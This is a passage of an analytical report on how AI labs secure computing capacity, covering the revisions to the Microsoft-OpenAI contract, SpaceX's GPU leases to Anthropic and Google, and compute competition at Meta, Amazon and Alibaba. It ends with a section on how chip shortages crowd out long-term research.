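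The right of first refusal lasted nine months. In October 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The 2019 agreement required approval from investors who had put in most of the money, and Microsoft had put in 85 per cent. According to GeekWire, a large financing led by SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the change by the end of the year.

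Microsoft agreed, and the settlement also changed the compute terms. Microsoft (2025) announced that OpenAI would buy a further $250 billion of Azure services and that Microsoft would give up its right of first refusal. Microsoft kept a stake of about 27 per cent that it valued at $135 billion. Axios' *What to know about OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft* (2025) argued that dropping the right suited both companies. OpenAI had already committed $1.4 trillion to infrastructure, far more than Microsoft would have wanted to finance. Six days after the deal closed, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon.

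OpenAI has promised to spend $250 billion with Microsoft, but Microsoft announced neither a number of chips nor a delivery schedule. That sum would rent roughly 500,000 GPUs for five years at the price Google pays SpaceX, about $8,400 per GPU a month, or roughly a million at half that price. How much computing OpenAI has secured therefore depends on unpublished pricing and delivery terms.

### The quarrel over Amazon

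Under the October agreement, OpenAI could run ChatGPT on any cloud but still had to keep its API on Azure. Other companies' software uses the API to send requests to OpenAI's models.

In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and the two companies planned to offer a service for AI agents on Amazon's cloud. Whether the October terms allowed this depended on whether the service was "stateless" or "stateful". A stateless service keeps nothing between requests, so each request must contain everything the model needs. A stateful service stores earlier steps, files and permissions, which an agent needs for a long task. Microsoft and OpenAI said jointly that Azure remained the exclusive host of the stateless API, while Amazon would host the new stateful service.

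An agent with a memory still has to call a model at every step, and each call can look much like an ordinary stateless request. In March the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering legal action. Microsoft could argue that Amazon was selling access to OpenAI's models under another name, and OpenAI could reply that customers were buying something the old API did not provide.

The restriction probably hurt OpenAI's sales more than its supply of chips. In a hypothetical case, OpenAI has 700 chips on Azure, with 300 serving the API and 400 serving ChatGPT, and another 100 idle at Amazon. If demand for the API rises by 100 chips, OpenAI can't serve it from Amazon, but it can move some ChatGPT traffic there and use the freed Azure chips for the API. Any further rise would leave OpenAI short of chips even without the restriction. The restriction itself would limit the API only if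 the API needed more than 700 chips. But a business that wanted to buy OpenAI's models through Amazon couldn't have done so, however many chips were free.

The two companies settled the matter on 27 April by changing the contract. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI could now sell all its products through any cloud. Azure remains OpenAI's primary cloud, and new products generally appear there first. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. It also keeps its share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030, up to a cap. The trade outlet Marketing Edge, which drew partly on Reuters, linked the change directly to the legal tension over Amazon. Microsoft's shares fell by about 3 per cent on the news, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*.

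| Terms from | Where OpenAI could get compute | What it promised Azure |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft only, unless Microsoft agreed otherwise | All its cloud business |
| January 2025 | Other suppliers if Microsoft declined; its own sites, mainly for research and training | A new "large" commitment of undisclosed size |
| October 2025 | Any supplier, but the API had to run on Azure | A further $250 billion |
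| April 2026 | Any supplier, for any product | No announced change to the $250 billion |

Over the same period OpenAI's compute supply grew, roughly quadrupling in 2025 alone. The new freedom to use other suppliers can't explain all of that growth, since data centres take longer than a year to plan and build. But Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, credited the move from one supplier to several with giving the company "compute certainty".

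### How Microsoft divides its own chips

OpenAI is one of several claimants on Microsoft's chips, and Microsoft has been more open than most companies about the order in which it supplies them. On an earnings call in January 2026, its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that Microsoft first uses new GPUs to meet growing demand from its own applications, chiefly the AI assistants Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot. It then supplies research and product development, including the AI specialists it has been hiring, and Azure's customers get "the remainder" (Microsoft, 2026).

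Azure's revenue grew 39 per cent in the year to that quarter. Hood said that if Microsoft had given Azure all the GPUs that came online in the previous two quarters, growth would have been "over 40". She gave no upper figure, but the transcript allows a rough estimate of what each point of growth was worth. Azure belongs to a segment that brought in about $25.5 billion in the same quarter a year earlier, so one point was worth at most $255 million. If Hood meant 41 per cent, Microsoft gave up no more than about $510 million of Azure revenue that quarter. The lost revenue would be higher over a full quarter, because some of the chips had only just arrived.

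Hood was answering an analyst who had pointed out that Microsoft's spending was rising faster than investors expected while Azure seemed to be growing more slowly. She had good reason to present the slower growth as a choice. But her account was quite specific, and Nadella backed it up on the same call. He said Microsoft did not want to maximise only one of its businesses, and that winning a Copilot customer mattered as much as winning an Azure customer. Stanciuc found Copilot still ahead of Azure customers in July.

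OpenAI is an Azure customer, but it may not have to wait for the remainder. Hood also told investors that many of the GPUs Microsoft was buying, including those for some of its largest customers, were already sold for most or all of their useful lives. OpenAI accounted for about 45 per cent of Microsoft's $625 billion of contracted future sales, or roughly $280 billion. These sales are consistent with Hood's order if Microsoft sets aside the chips it has contracted to deliver and applies the order to the rest.

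On that reading, if 1,000 chips arrive and Microsoft owes 500 to customers with contracts, including OpenAI, it has 500 left to divide. Copilot might take 250, research 100 and other Azure customers 150. If Copilot then needs 100 more, the other Azure customers get only 50, but OpenAI still receives everything it has under contract. If OpenAI wants more than that, it has to wait with the other Azure customers for a share of the 50.

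Nadella described running OpenAI's models for the Copilots as one of Microsoft's highest-volume jobs. Giving Copilot priority for chips brings OpenAI's models to more users, but OpenAI's researchers cannot use those chips to train their next model.

Even Microsoft's own businesses can run short of capacity. Hale (2026), in *Microsoft forced to turn to AWS to boost GitHub cloud capacity*, reported that GitHub, Microsoft's software-development service, had turned to Amazon for extra capacity because it was outgrowing Azure. This was general cloud capacity, not necessarily accelerators, but it suggests that priority access is of limited use when total capacity is too low.

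### Microsoft's own researchers

Microsoft's support for OpenAI also took computing away from its own AI teams, as Nadella testified in the Musk trial in May 2026. According to GeekWire, he said Microsoft could not give OpenAI and itself a supercomputer each, so backing OpenAI meant giving up what its own teams could have done with the capacity. He called the investment a "one-way door". Microsoft was a defendant, and stressing how much it had risked on OpenAI helped its case, but the admission is also unflattering to Nadella's management of the company's own research.

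Much less is publicly known about which Microsoft teams lost compute and how much they lost. GeekWire's account of the testimony does not give a number of chips or single out Microsoft Research, the company's long-established research division. In March 2023 The Information reported that Microsoft was rationing AI hardware among its internal teams so that it would have enough for its new Bing chatbot and forthcoming Office features. Those products used OpenAI's technology but were Microsoft's own, so a Microsoft researcher whose project stalled that spring might have blamed OpenAI when the chips had gone to Bing.

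Microsoft may still have been right to favour OpenAI. McLaughlin and Holmes's *How Microsoft’s Stumbles Led to Its OpenAI Alliance* cites three employees who said the company had been very slow to turn its AI research into products. In 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote that he had become "very, very worried" about how far Microsoft trailed Google in training models. He and Nadella decided that OpenAI's work on language models was the best bet. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, disagreed and wanted the company to do the work itself, according to Nadella's deposition. ChatGPT's success suggests Nadella was right about OpenAI, though nobody knows what Microsoft's researchers would have done with the same machines.

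Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that the company had spent about $100 billion on the partnership, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft made $30 billion from OpenAI in 2 years*. Microsoft invested only about $13 billion in OpenAI directly, so most of the $100 billion presumably went on data centres and their operation. The equipment will keep generating revenue for years, so comparing the spending with the $30 billion of revenue to date makes the deal look worse than it is.

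Microsoft has since built a lab of its own. In March 2024 it hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, to run its consumer AI division. In documents from the FTC study, executives at one company agreed that it made no sense to "double-spend" by paying for both a partner's models and its own. One unnamed cloud company described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models became competitive. Microsoft may not have written either document, but it has moved from something like the first position to the second.

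In August 2025, Suleyman's team released a preview of a language model it had trained on about 15,000 H100s, when OpenAI already had several hundred thousand. The October 2025 agreement then explicitly allowed Microsoft to work alone or with other partners toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work.

If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before an expert panel had confirmed that OpenAI had reached it, the contract would limit the size of Microsoft's models, measured in compute. An agreement with a customer could thus restrict how Microsoft used its own chips. The limits were probably loose at first, since Microsoft said the thresholds were far larger than the systems used to train the leading models at the time.

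By January 2026 the lab, now called the superintelligence team, had high priority for compute. Hood put research ahead of uncontracted Azure customers, and Nadella said that Microsoft would use Maia 200, its new in-house accelerator, to generate training data for the team. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* interpreted the effort as an attempt to avoid paying other companies' profit margins. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reported that Microsoft presented its own frontier models at its annual developer conference in June.

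OpenAI now buys computing from Microsoft, which has a competing lab, but Microsoft would risk much of its AI revenue by treating OpenAI badly. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reported an analysis of company filings that found about 70 per cent of Microsoft's AI revenue came from OpenAI. Microsoft therefore has a strong reason to deliver the computing it has sold, but also to find other uses for its next chips so that it depends less on one customer.

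### How safe each claim is

OpenAI's claim to compute is safer than DeepMind's if the larger company changes its mind about who should get the chips. If Microsoft decided that Copilot needed 50,000 of the chips it had sold to OpenAI, it would have to buy them back or break a contract, whereas Google's CEO could move 50,000 of DeepMind's chips to Search after talking to the head of the lab.

A contract helps less when the chips arrive late, because the customer can usually expect only a lower fee or the right to leave, as in Google's lease from SpaceX. Neither makes up for a delayed training run. OpenAI can protect itself by spreading its orders among several suppliers, which it could not do freely until 2025. DeepMind depends on what Google can build, buy or rent for it.

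DeepMind is better placed than OpenAI to get more compute at short notice. If one of its experiments went far better than expected, Google could give it another 20,000 chips by pausing something else. OpenAI would first have to reassign its own chips, perhaps taking some from ChatGPT, and then look for a seller. If compute were scarce, it would pay a high price for quick delivery, much as Anthropic did in 2026.

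The largest difference is that OpenAI must pay for the chips it has committed to even if it doesn't need them all when they arrive, whereas DeepMind can ask for fewer and leave Google to find another use for the rest. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was a little over $20 billion, and its commitments that October were about 70 times as large, although the payments stretch over many years and the company was growing very fast. If the price of renting chips falls, or if its researchers learn to do the same work with half the computing, the contracts could leave OpenAI with expensive machines it doesn't want.

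Microsoft and OpenAI have announced three major revisions to their contract since the start of 2025, each when at least one side wanted something that the existing terms did not allow. In October 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure, and the resulting deal gave it more freedom to buy computing elsewhere along with a very large spending commitment. OpenAI has to persuade Microsoft only when it wants to change the terms, whereas DeepMind's managers have to persuade Pichai every year. But OpenAI also has to persuade investors that it can pay for what it has already promised to buy.

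## The lab's claim at SpaceX, Meta, Amazon and Alibaba

Google DeepMind competes for chips with a large cloud division and several popular products, and one chief executive decides between them. Labs at other companies face different competition. SpaceX began renting chips to its lab's rivals three months after it agreed to buy the lab. Meta's lab competes mainly with the advertising business that pays for it. Like Google, Amazon and Alibaba each have a big cloud business and a model team, but Amazon can also sell its customers models from labs it doesn't own.

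### A rocket company buys a lab

On 2 February 2026 SpaceX announced that it was buying xAI, the lab that Elon Musk founded in 2023 and that makes the Grok models. The deal valued the combined company at $1.3 trillion, according to PitchBook (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that in May Musk dissolved xAI into SpaceX under the name SpaceXAI. SpaceX reports the lab's results in an AI segment that also includes the social network X, so the segment's figures don't show how the lab alone is doing.

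The merger gave the lab a parent willing to spend heavily on it. In the first quarter of 2026, SpaceX put $7.7 billion of its $10.1 billion in capital spending into AI, according to its June prospectus. But the AI segment's operating loss of $2.5 billion that quarter was about twice the profit of the division that runs Starlink, the satellite internet service. SpaceX was also paying for Starship, its new rocket, on which it had spent $3 billion in research and development in 2025. SpaceX could not fund all this from its profits for long. It was preparing to sell shares to the public in June, and began looking for customers to rent its computing capacity.

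### Why Colossus 1 went to a rival

On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would take all the capacity at Colossus 1 in Memphis, the first large data centre built for SpaceX's AI lab. The site had more than 300 megawatts of power and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. SpaceX put the combined power of Colossus 1 and its newer neighbour, Colossus II, at about 1,000 megawatts, so the deal gave a competitor nearly a third of the two sites' capacity.

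Bloomberg reported in June that SpaceX had struggled to use the site itself. Besides the mismatched chips, Constantin's summary of the report mentions an ageing network and slow links to two other campuses more than ten miles away. The Information's sources gave a similar account, which 虎嗅网's *合计700亿美元* (2026) summarises in Chinese. According to that summary, Colossus 1 combined H100, H200 and GB200 chips, and the mixture hampered training so badly that the lab moved the work to Colossus II.

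Mixed chips and slow links slow down a large training run because the chips usually work in steps, and all of them must finish a step and exchange results before any starts the next. If every chip gets the same amount of work and half of them are twice as fast, the faster half sits idle for half of each step. Engineers can give the faster chips more work, but they have to rebalance it whenever the mixture changes. A slow link between buildings also leaves chips idle, because it delays the exchange of results.

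Serving has much looser hardware requirements than training, because a small group of matching chips can answer a user's request independently of the rest of the building. Colossus 1 could therefore be poorly suited to training Grok but still run Claude well. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reported that Anthropic would use the capacity mainly to serve its subscribers.

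The lab was also short of people who could have used the chips. A source told The Information that by mid-May its pre-training team, which handles the first and largest stage of building a model, had fewer than five members, down from more than 20 a year before. Eight of xAI's co-founders had left. An employee had accidentally deleted training data for the coding model, losing two or three weeks' work. A team that small can't pursue many ideas at once, though it can keep many chips busy with one big run, so an extra 10,000 chips was probably worth less to this lab than to a fully staffed one.

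These accounts rest on unnamed sources, but they are consistent with one another and with the decision to move training to Colossus II. They don't show that Colossus 1 was useless to the lab, which could have used it to run small experiments or serve Grok. But the software developer Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, suspected that demand for Grok had fallen well short of what xAI had built for. SpaceX reported that 117 million people a month used Grok's AI features in early 2026, though that figure includes people who used them on X and is weak evidence of how much computing they used.

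The lease soon grew beyond Colossus 1, so it no longer looked like just a way to dispose of an awkward building. SpaceX's June prospectus put the total at about 325,000 GPUs across both sites, which implies that roughly 100,000 of them were in Colossus II, where the lab was training its next flagship, Grok 5. The Deep Dive reported that Anthropic was adding GB200 chips there throughout June. Bloomberg's explanation for the lease doesn't cover those chips, because Colossus II had been built to avoid the problems of Colossus 1.

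The wording of SpaceX's filings changed too. The Deep Dive reports that in May, SpaceX described the deal as a way to "monetize unused compute capacity in our infrastructure". In June, it described monetizing "a portion of the compute capacity" and added that it had enough for both its own models and its tenants. Lawyers revise a prospectus for many reasons, so the change is only a hint. SpaceX had a legal duty not to mislead investors about having enough, but it could have said "enough" even if its lab would gladly have used more.

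### Selling shares and buying data

Analysts told Fortune that SpaceX made the Anthropic deal because of its coming share sale, since the deal gave it a famous customer and a credible cloud business to show investors. Antoine Chkaiban of New Street Research estimated at the time that the deal would bring in $3 billion to $4 billion a year. SpaceX disclosed later that month that the price was $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year.

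Google's lease, at $920 million a month, followed on 5 June. Reuters' *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that SpaceX's shares were due to begin trading the following week. Alderson pointed out that Google owned a large stake in SpaceX and so stood to gain from a successful share sale. He thought this partly explained the deal, along with a real shortage of GPUs and SpaceX's unusual speed at building data centres. He estimated that the two leases would repay about $40 billion of construction costs in 18 months, before running costs and depreciation. At those prices, SpaceX would have had good reason to rent out chips even without a planned share sale.

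SpaceX also used its chips to get things the lab lacked. In April it had agreed to supply computing to Cursor, a company whose software helps programmers write code, and to work with it on AI models. In return SpaceX got an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares. If SpaceX decided against buying, it would owe Cursor $10 billion, most of it described as a deferred fee for services. SpaceX wrote in its prospectus that it expected data from Cursor's users to improve Grok.

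SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 15 August. Around then, Musk told Cursor's staff that xAI had "fallen behind", according to five unnamed insiders whose account Pearl (2026), in *Not 'Used to Losing'*, relayed from The Information. The deal gave the lab better data, but the lab now also had to share chips with Cursor's developers.

### The right to take chips back

Musk wrote in late May that "SpaceX has not committed to leasing Colossus for years", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. SpaceX also told investors in its prospectus that the arrangement would let it reassign the capacity to its own projects.

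The short term also helped SpaceX keep the contracts private, as Cape Fear Advisors (2026) traced through the filings in *Anthropic and SpaceX*. American securities rules can require a company to publish a contract on which its business substantially depends. The day after Musk's post, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission asked SpaceX what thought it had given to filing the Anthropic agreements. Its lawyers replied on 1 June that SpaceX did not depend on them. They said it could easily redeploy the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models, and either side could leave on 90 days' notice. This flexibility, they wrote, was "a reason why the Company negotiated for a termination provision". Musk may also sincerely have wanted to keep the chips available for Grok.

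Under the June terms, either side could have given notice from about August and ended the lease by early November. Instead, SpaceX rented Anthropic more capacity. In the registration statement for its own share sale, filed on 26 October, Anthropic disclosed that the two companies had signed and amended several agreements since May. Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion over terms running into 2029. The fee would be about $3.1 billion a month, nearly two and a half times the June rate, once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December.

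The amendments also postponed the date on which SpaceX could ask for its chips back.

| Lease | Monthly fee at full delivery | Earliest notice | Earliest exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June terms | $1.25 billion | August 2026 | Early November 2026 |
| Anthropic, amended terms disclosed in October | About $3.1 billion for two agreements | January and March 2027 | April and May 2027 |
| Google | $920 million | End of 2026 | End of March 2027 |

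Suppose that in mid-October 2026 SpaceX's lab had found a promising training method and wanted another 50,000 chips for it. Under the June terms, SpaceX could have given Anthropic notice immediately and had the chips by mid-January. Under the amended terms, it would have had to wait until April. Google could take the same number from one of its own products within days. SpaceX's right to give notice seems to cover each agreement as a whole, so it would probably have to negotiate to take back only a small part of the capacity.

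The main obstacle is the money. At the full rate, Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $37 billion a year, roughly twice SpaceX's 2025 revenue. Musk would need to expect a great deal from Grok to give that up. Lenders may also object to losing the rent. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) cites analysts' forecasts that the company's debt will rise from about $51 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029. The rent would help pay the interest.

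Anthropic also has reason to worry about the clause. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that SpaceX could end its leases before the capacity meant to replace them arrives. Anthropic expects to spend about $45.8 billion in the year to September 2027 on committed capacity from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and others. SpaceX's chips would cost it nearly as much over a full year, so losing them at 90 days' notice could leave many Claude users without service. Ending the leases could therefore hurt a competitor of Musk's as well as help his own lab, but he would be turning away his largest customer, and other tenants would notice.

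The tenant can also use the clause. When Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on some older chips, SpaceX offered them to others below the going rate. This suggests that SpaceX was too optimistic in June when it told regulators how easily it could redeploy the capacity. A tenant's departure is an opportunity for the lab, because SpaceX gives up less rent by keeping the chips for research, but SpaceX was looking for another tenant.

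### November at SpaceX

By the autumn the AI segment was mostly a rental business. Its quarterly revenue grew ninefold between the first and third quarters of 2026, mostly because of the leases.

| Quarter of 2026 | AI segment revenue | Of which from the new leases |
|---|---|---|
| First | $0.82 billion | None |
| Second | $2.56 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Third | $7.56 billion | At least $5.03 billion |

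The second-quarter split comes from SiliconANGLE. SpaceX gave no split for the third quarter, but Cape Fear Advisors found in SpaceX's quarterly report that an unnamed "Customer B" had supplied 34.5 per cent of the company's $14.6 billion revenue, or $5.03 billion. Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic. The remaining $2.5 billion of AI revenue came from Google's reduced payments before October, advertising on X, Grok subscriptions and, from mid-August, Cursor.

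SpaceX's whole AI segment, which includes X, Grok and Cursor as well as the compute leases, brought in 52 per cent of the company's revenue in the third quarter. Udinmwen reported that SpaceX now makes more than half its money from renting out compute alone. For that to be true of the third quarter, other tenants would have had to pay about $2.3 billion on top of Anthropic's $5.03 billion, leaving less than $300 million from X, Grok and Cursor together. In the second quarter, before it included Cursor, the segment earned nearly $1 billion from sources other than the leases.

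The claim could soon come true, though. Faisal (2026), in *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI*, relays a New York Times report that Google was paying roughly $800 million a month, less than the contracted $920 million. SpaceX may have delivered fewer GPUs than it promised, which would have entitled Google to a proportionally lower fee, but the report doesn't establish the reason. At $800 million a month from Google and $3.1 billion a month from Anthropic, the two tenants would pay $11.7 billion a quarter, more than the $9.5 billion SpaceX earned from everyone except Anthropic in the third quarter.

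The rents turned SpaceX's operating loss of $143 million in the second quarter into a profit of $2.8 billion in the third. They fell far short of paying for its expansion. Gerut reports capital spending of $19.6 billion for the quarter, nearly four times what Anthropic paid. Thomas Kurian of Google argues that selling chips to rivals helps pay for a company's own research. This is more plausible for SpaceX than for Google, because SpaceX had been losing money and now has more to spend. Whether SpaceX's own lab benefits depends on how many of the new chips go to tenants.

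The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm* reported that Musk embraced leasing out computing capacity after initial reluctance, and that talks took place over the summer about leasing some to Microsoft. In November, according to three people who spoke to the Times, he told staff that SpaceX was falling behind in AI and that how much money each chip earned mattered more than benchmark scores. He said companies that could not cover the cost of their chips might go bankrupt or end up renting them out. He reportedly renamed the engineers' group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026).

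Musk had also warned that wasting GPUs was a firing offence, so engineers now had to show that what they were running was worth more than the rent. That demand is reasonable, because a lab that ignored it could waste a lot of money. But earnings per chip is a poor test of a training run, which earns nothing until the model is finished. A lab that applied the test literally would use every chip for serving or lease it to tenants. Musk evidently doesn't, because by December he was trying to rent chips elsewhere to serve Grok so that all the unleased capacity in Colossus II could go to training.

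According to people who spoke to The Information for *Elon Musk's AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*, SpaceX laid off around 60 members of the Grok Imagine team, which makes images and video, within a week in November. That was most of the team. Video takes far more computing per request than text, and Musk had just told everyone to count what each chip earned, so the product was an obvious target. The layoffs show only that SpaceX cut staff, because it has not published whether Imagine's chips went to the lab's other work or to a tenant.

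SpaceX also hasn't published how many chips the lab has kept overall, so the lab may have more than it had before the leases, given how fast SpaceX is building. The filings do show that sometime between June and late October, Musk committed more capacity to Anthropic and gave up his right to reclaim it until the following year.

### Meta

Meta's lab competes for compute with the systems that decide which posts, videos and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram. These systems are also large neural networks, and they need an enormous number of chips because Meta has to train them on recent behaviour and run them every time someone opens an app. Some of this work runs on processors that Meta designed for recommendation, which would be of little use for training a language model, but much of it runs on the same GPUs that the lab wants.

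Advertising has a strong claim on Meta's compute because it brings in money quickly and Meta can measure the result. Meta's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was about $51 billion, nearly all of it from advertising. A better ranking model that raised revenue by 1 per cent would bring in about $510 million more a quarter, enough to rent some 20,000 GPUs at the price Google pays SpaceX. Meta's engineers can test a change on a small share of users and know within weeks whether it works, and the lab has nothing comparable to offer.

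On an earnings call in October 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors that the core business could profitably use much more compute than Meta had been able to give it. He was defending very high spending on data centres, and argued partly that advertising could absorb the chips if superintelligence took longer than he hoped. If he was right, Meta was withholding chips from a use that would have made money immediately, and the lab was probably getting some of them. But the lab could also easily lose those chips, because Meta already had a profitable use for them, whereas Google would have to find new customers or products for DeepMind's.

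Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes, so he largely decides how its compute is divided. He created Meta Superintelligence Labs in mid-2025 and put Alexandr Wang, who had run the data company Scale AI, in charge. Epoch AI's rough estimate is that it had about a million H100-equivalents by the end of that year.

Meta's older research group, FAIR, lost jobs even though it was inside the lab. The AI researcher Yann LeCun set it up in 2013 to do open-ended research, and it later became part of the new organisation. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs across that organisation, including some at FAIR, but spared the small group building its flagship models. LeCun left soon afterwards to found a company. The available information is mostly about staff, and Meta has not published how many chips FAIR had before or after the changes.

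In 2026 Meta also moved to sell spare capacity to outsiders, though much less is public about this than about SpaceX's leases. SemiAnalysis thought that Meta, like SpaceX, could earn good rents this way and still take the chips back for research. In the same year Meta was renting TPUs from Google and wanted more access to Gemini than Google would give it. A company can reasonably buy and sell compute at the same time if its spare chips are in the wrong place or are free only until a training run begins. But once Meta has paying customers, its lab has to compete with them for compute, as well as with advertising.

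### Amazon

Amazon develops its Nova models in-house and sells computing to two much better-known labs, Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic has committed $110 billion to Amazon's cloud, according to its draft registration statement, which Parekh (2026) summarised in *AI* in October. Anthropic also committed almost exactly the same amount to Google's cloud. OpenAI has a $38 billion contract with Amazon. Amazon has invested in both labs, so it profits from their success as both a supplier and an investor.

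Like DeepMind, the Nova team has no contract for compute, whereas the outside labs do. But Google needs Gemini for Search and its other products, while Amazon can offer Claude to its cloud customers and has used it in its voice assistant, Alexa. When Amazon rents chips to Anthropic, it is paid for them and may well get a better model to sell than its own team would have produced.

The case for Nova is that depending on suppliers is risky and expensive. Anthropic can raise its prices, and it also runs Claude on Google's and Microsoft's clouds. An in-house team also gives Amazon a demanding first user for its own chip, Trainium, although Anthropic already does this on a much larger scale. Amazon built Project Rainier, a huge cluster of Trainium chips, largely for Anthropic.

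In December 2025 Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, put the Nova model team and the chip designers under Peter DeSantis, who had spent years running the cloud division's infrastructure. This may help the Nova team, since its boss now also oversees the development of the chips it needs. But it could hurt the team if DeSantis controls its share of chips and his background leads him to favor cloud customers. The number of chips the team gets is not public.

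### Alibaba

Alibaba develops the Qwen models and runs one of China's largest cloud businesses. It has the same conflict as Google but is less able to resolve it by buying more chips, because American export controls restrict the sale of the best Nvidia chips to China. Alibaba needs chips to train Qwen, to supply outside cloud customers, many of whom run Qwen themselves, and to serve users of the Qwen app, which it has been promoting to consumers since late 2025.

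Lin Junyang, who led the technical work on Qwen, left in early 2026. Reports around that time said the team was short of chips while Alibaba Cloud was selling them to others. Both could easily be true, since every cloud company with a lab sells chips that its researchers would like to have. But the lab may not have been able to use the chips Alibaba was selling. Some would have been older chips suited to serving models, or scattered in small lots, and Alibaba had promised others to customers.

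The evidence that Lin left because of compute is weak. He gave no reason in his public farewell, and press reports also linked his departure to a reorganisation of the team. Someone who loses authority in a reorganisation may also lose control over chips, so the two explanations are hard to separate. A compute shortage could have made the job less attractive without being the reason he left.

Eddie Wu was then chief executive of both Alibaba Group and Alibaba Cloud, so the Qwen team had to bring any complaint about the cloud business to the man who ran it. At Google, the heads of the lab and the cloud division each make their case for compute to Sundar Pichai, who can hear them as equals. Wu may have been fair, and he had publicly made AI the group's priority, but he was more directly responsible for the cloud division's revenue than Pichai is.

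### Who competes, who decides and who can take chips back

| Owner | Lab's main competitors for chips | Who decides | Can the owner take chips back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Anthropic and Google as tenants | Elon Musk | Yes, on 90 days' notice from 2027 |
| Meta | Advertising and recommendations, and lately tenants | Mark Zuckerberg | At once from its own products; terms with tenants unclear |
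| Amazon | Anthropic, OpenAI and other cloud customers | Andy Jassy | Not easily, where customers hold long commitments |
| Alibaba | Cloud customers and its own apps | Eddie Wu | Unclear |

At Google, as at the other four companies, a lab without a contract competes for compute with work that brings in money sooner, and the chief executive makes the final decision. Amazon is otherwise the most similar to Google, because both have promised Anthropic capacity for years ahead and could not give those chips to their own researchers without breaking that promise. DeepMind still has a stronger claim to compute than Amazon's Nova team, because Google has no ready substitute for Gemini.

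Musk and Zuckerberg have more freedom than the other parent companies' leaders to decide how much compute their labs get. Each controls his company's votes, and neither runs a long-established cloud business with thousands of customers to satisfy. Their labs can therefore gain or lose a great deal of compute very quickly. This helped Meta's lab in 2025, when Zuckerberg spent heavily on it even though the advertising team wanted more chips. At SpaceX, the lab got three quarters of the capital spending in one three-month period, and in the next a competitor began moving into the lab's newest data centre.

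A company's right to take back its chips does not entitle its own lab to them. SpaceX has a clearer right to reclaim its chips than Google has to reclaim those it sold to Anthropic, and so far it has agreed to wait longer before using that right. Meta can move GPUs from advertising to its lab without asking anyone, but it can move them back just as easily. A researcher at either company would learn more by asking what the chief executive expects from the next model than by studying the notice period in the leases.

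## Crowding out: which research loses when chips are short

Crowding out happens when one kind of work loses chips because they went to another kind. Managers can also stop a project because they no longer believe in it, and the two may look the same to the researcher who loses the chips. A project was crowded out only if the lab would have run it with chips to spare.

Suppose a project needs 1,000 chips for a quarter. In 2021 the lab values the work at $10 million and could earn $5 million by using the chips elsewhere, so it goes ahead. By late 2026 the same number of chips would earn about $25 million at the price Google pays SpaceX. If the lab still values the work at $10 million, more profitable uses crowd it out. If the chips could still earn only $5 million elsewhere but managers had cut their estimate of the work's value to $3 million, the project would have ended because of their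 change of judgement. When both changes happen, either would have been enough, and nobody can really say which one ended the project.

At Google, the success of ChatGPT made chips scarcer and changed what leaders wanted. 鲍, in *诺贝尔奖得主让位，联合创始人布林复出*, relays a Financial Times report that executives had become unhappy with how little attention Demis Hassabis paid to commercial needs. One grievance was his decision to give away AlphaFold, the system for predicting protein structures that won him a Nobel prize. A person close to Google disputed that there was any tension.

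*Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026) reports that Google co-founder Sergey Brin had been urging staff to commit fully to Gemini. One source told Cai that Brin also used his influence to steer resources towards recursive self-improvement, AI that improves itself without human help. Leaders with these priorities might turn down a project like AlphaFold even if they had plenty of chips.

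Crowding out can be the right choice, since a company should drop work that is worth less to it than the chips would earn elsewhere. But a company counts only the benefits it can capture. AlphaFold helped biologists around the world but earned Google almost nothing directly. When chips become expensive, such research is among the first to look unaffordable, even if it is worth far more to the world than the project that replaces it.

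### How a shortage changes what people study

Much long-term research is lost before any manager refuses a request, because researchers learn which kinds of work get chips. Andrew Dai, who left Google's AI lab to found a start-up, told Bloomberg that people who want more compute often choose short-term questions whose answers might go into the next Gemini. Leaders find these requests more sensible. A researcher who would like to spend two years on a new way for models to learn from video might instead propose a small change that raises Gemini's video scores by spring. Google's records would show that a video project got its chips, but would not include the two-year idea.

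Researchers also move towards the people who control chips. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023, told Bloomberg that some work on language models although their real interests lie elsewhere. He said they are drawn by compute, promotion and a share in the glory of the big training run, and that "you won't have any accelerators if you don't" work on language models.

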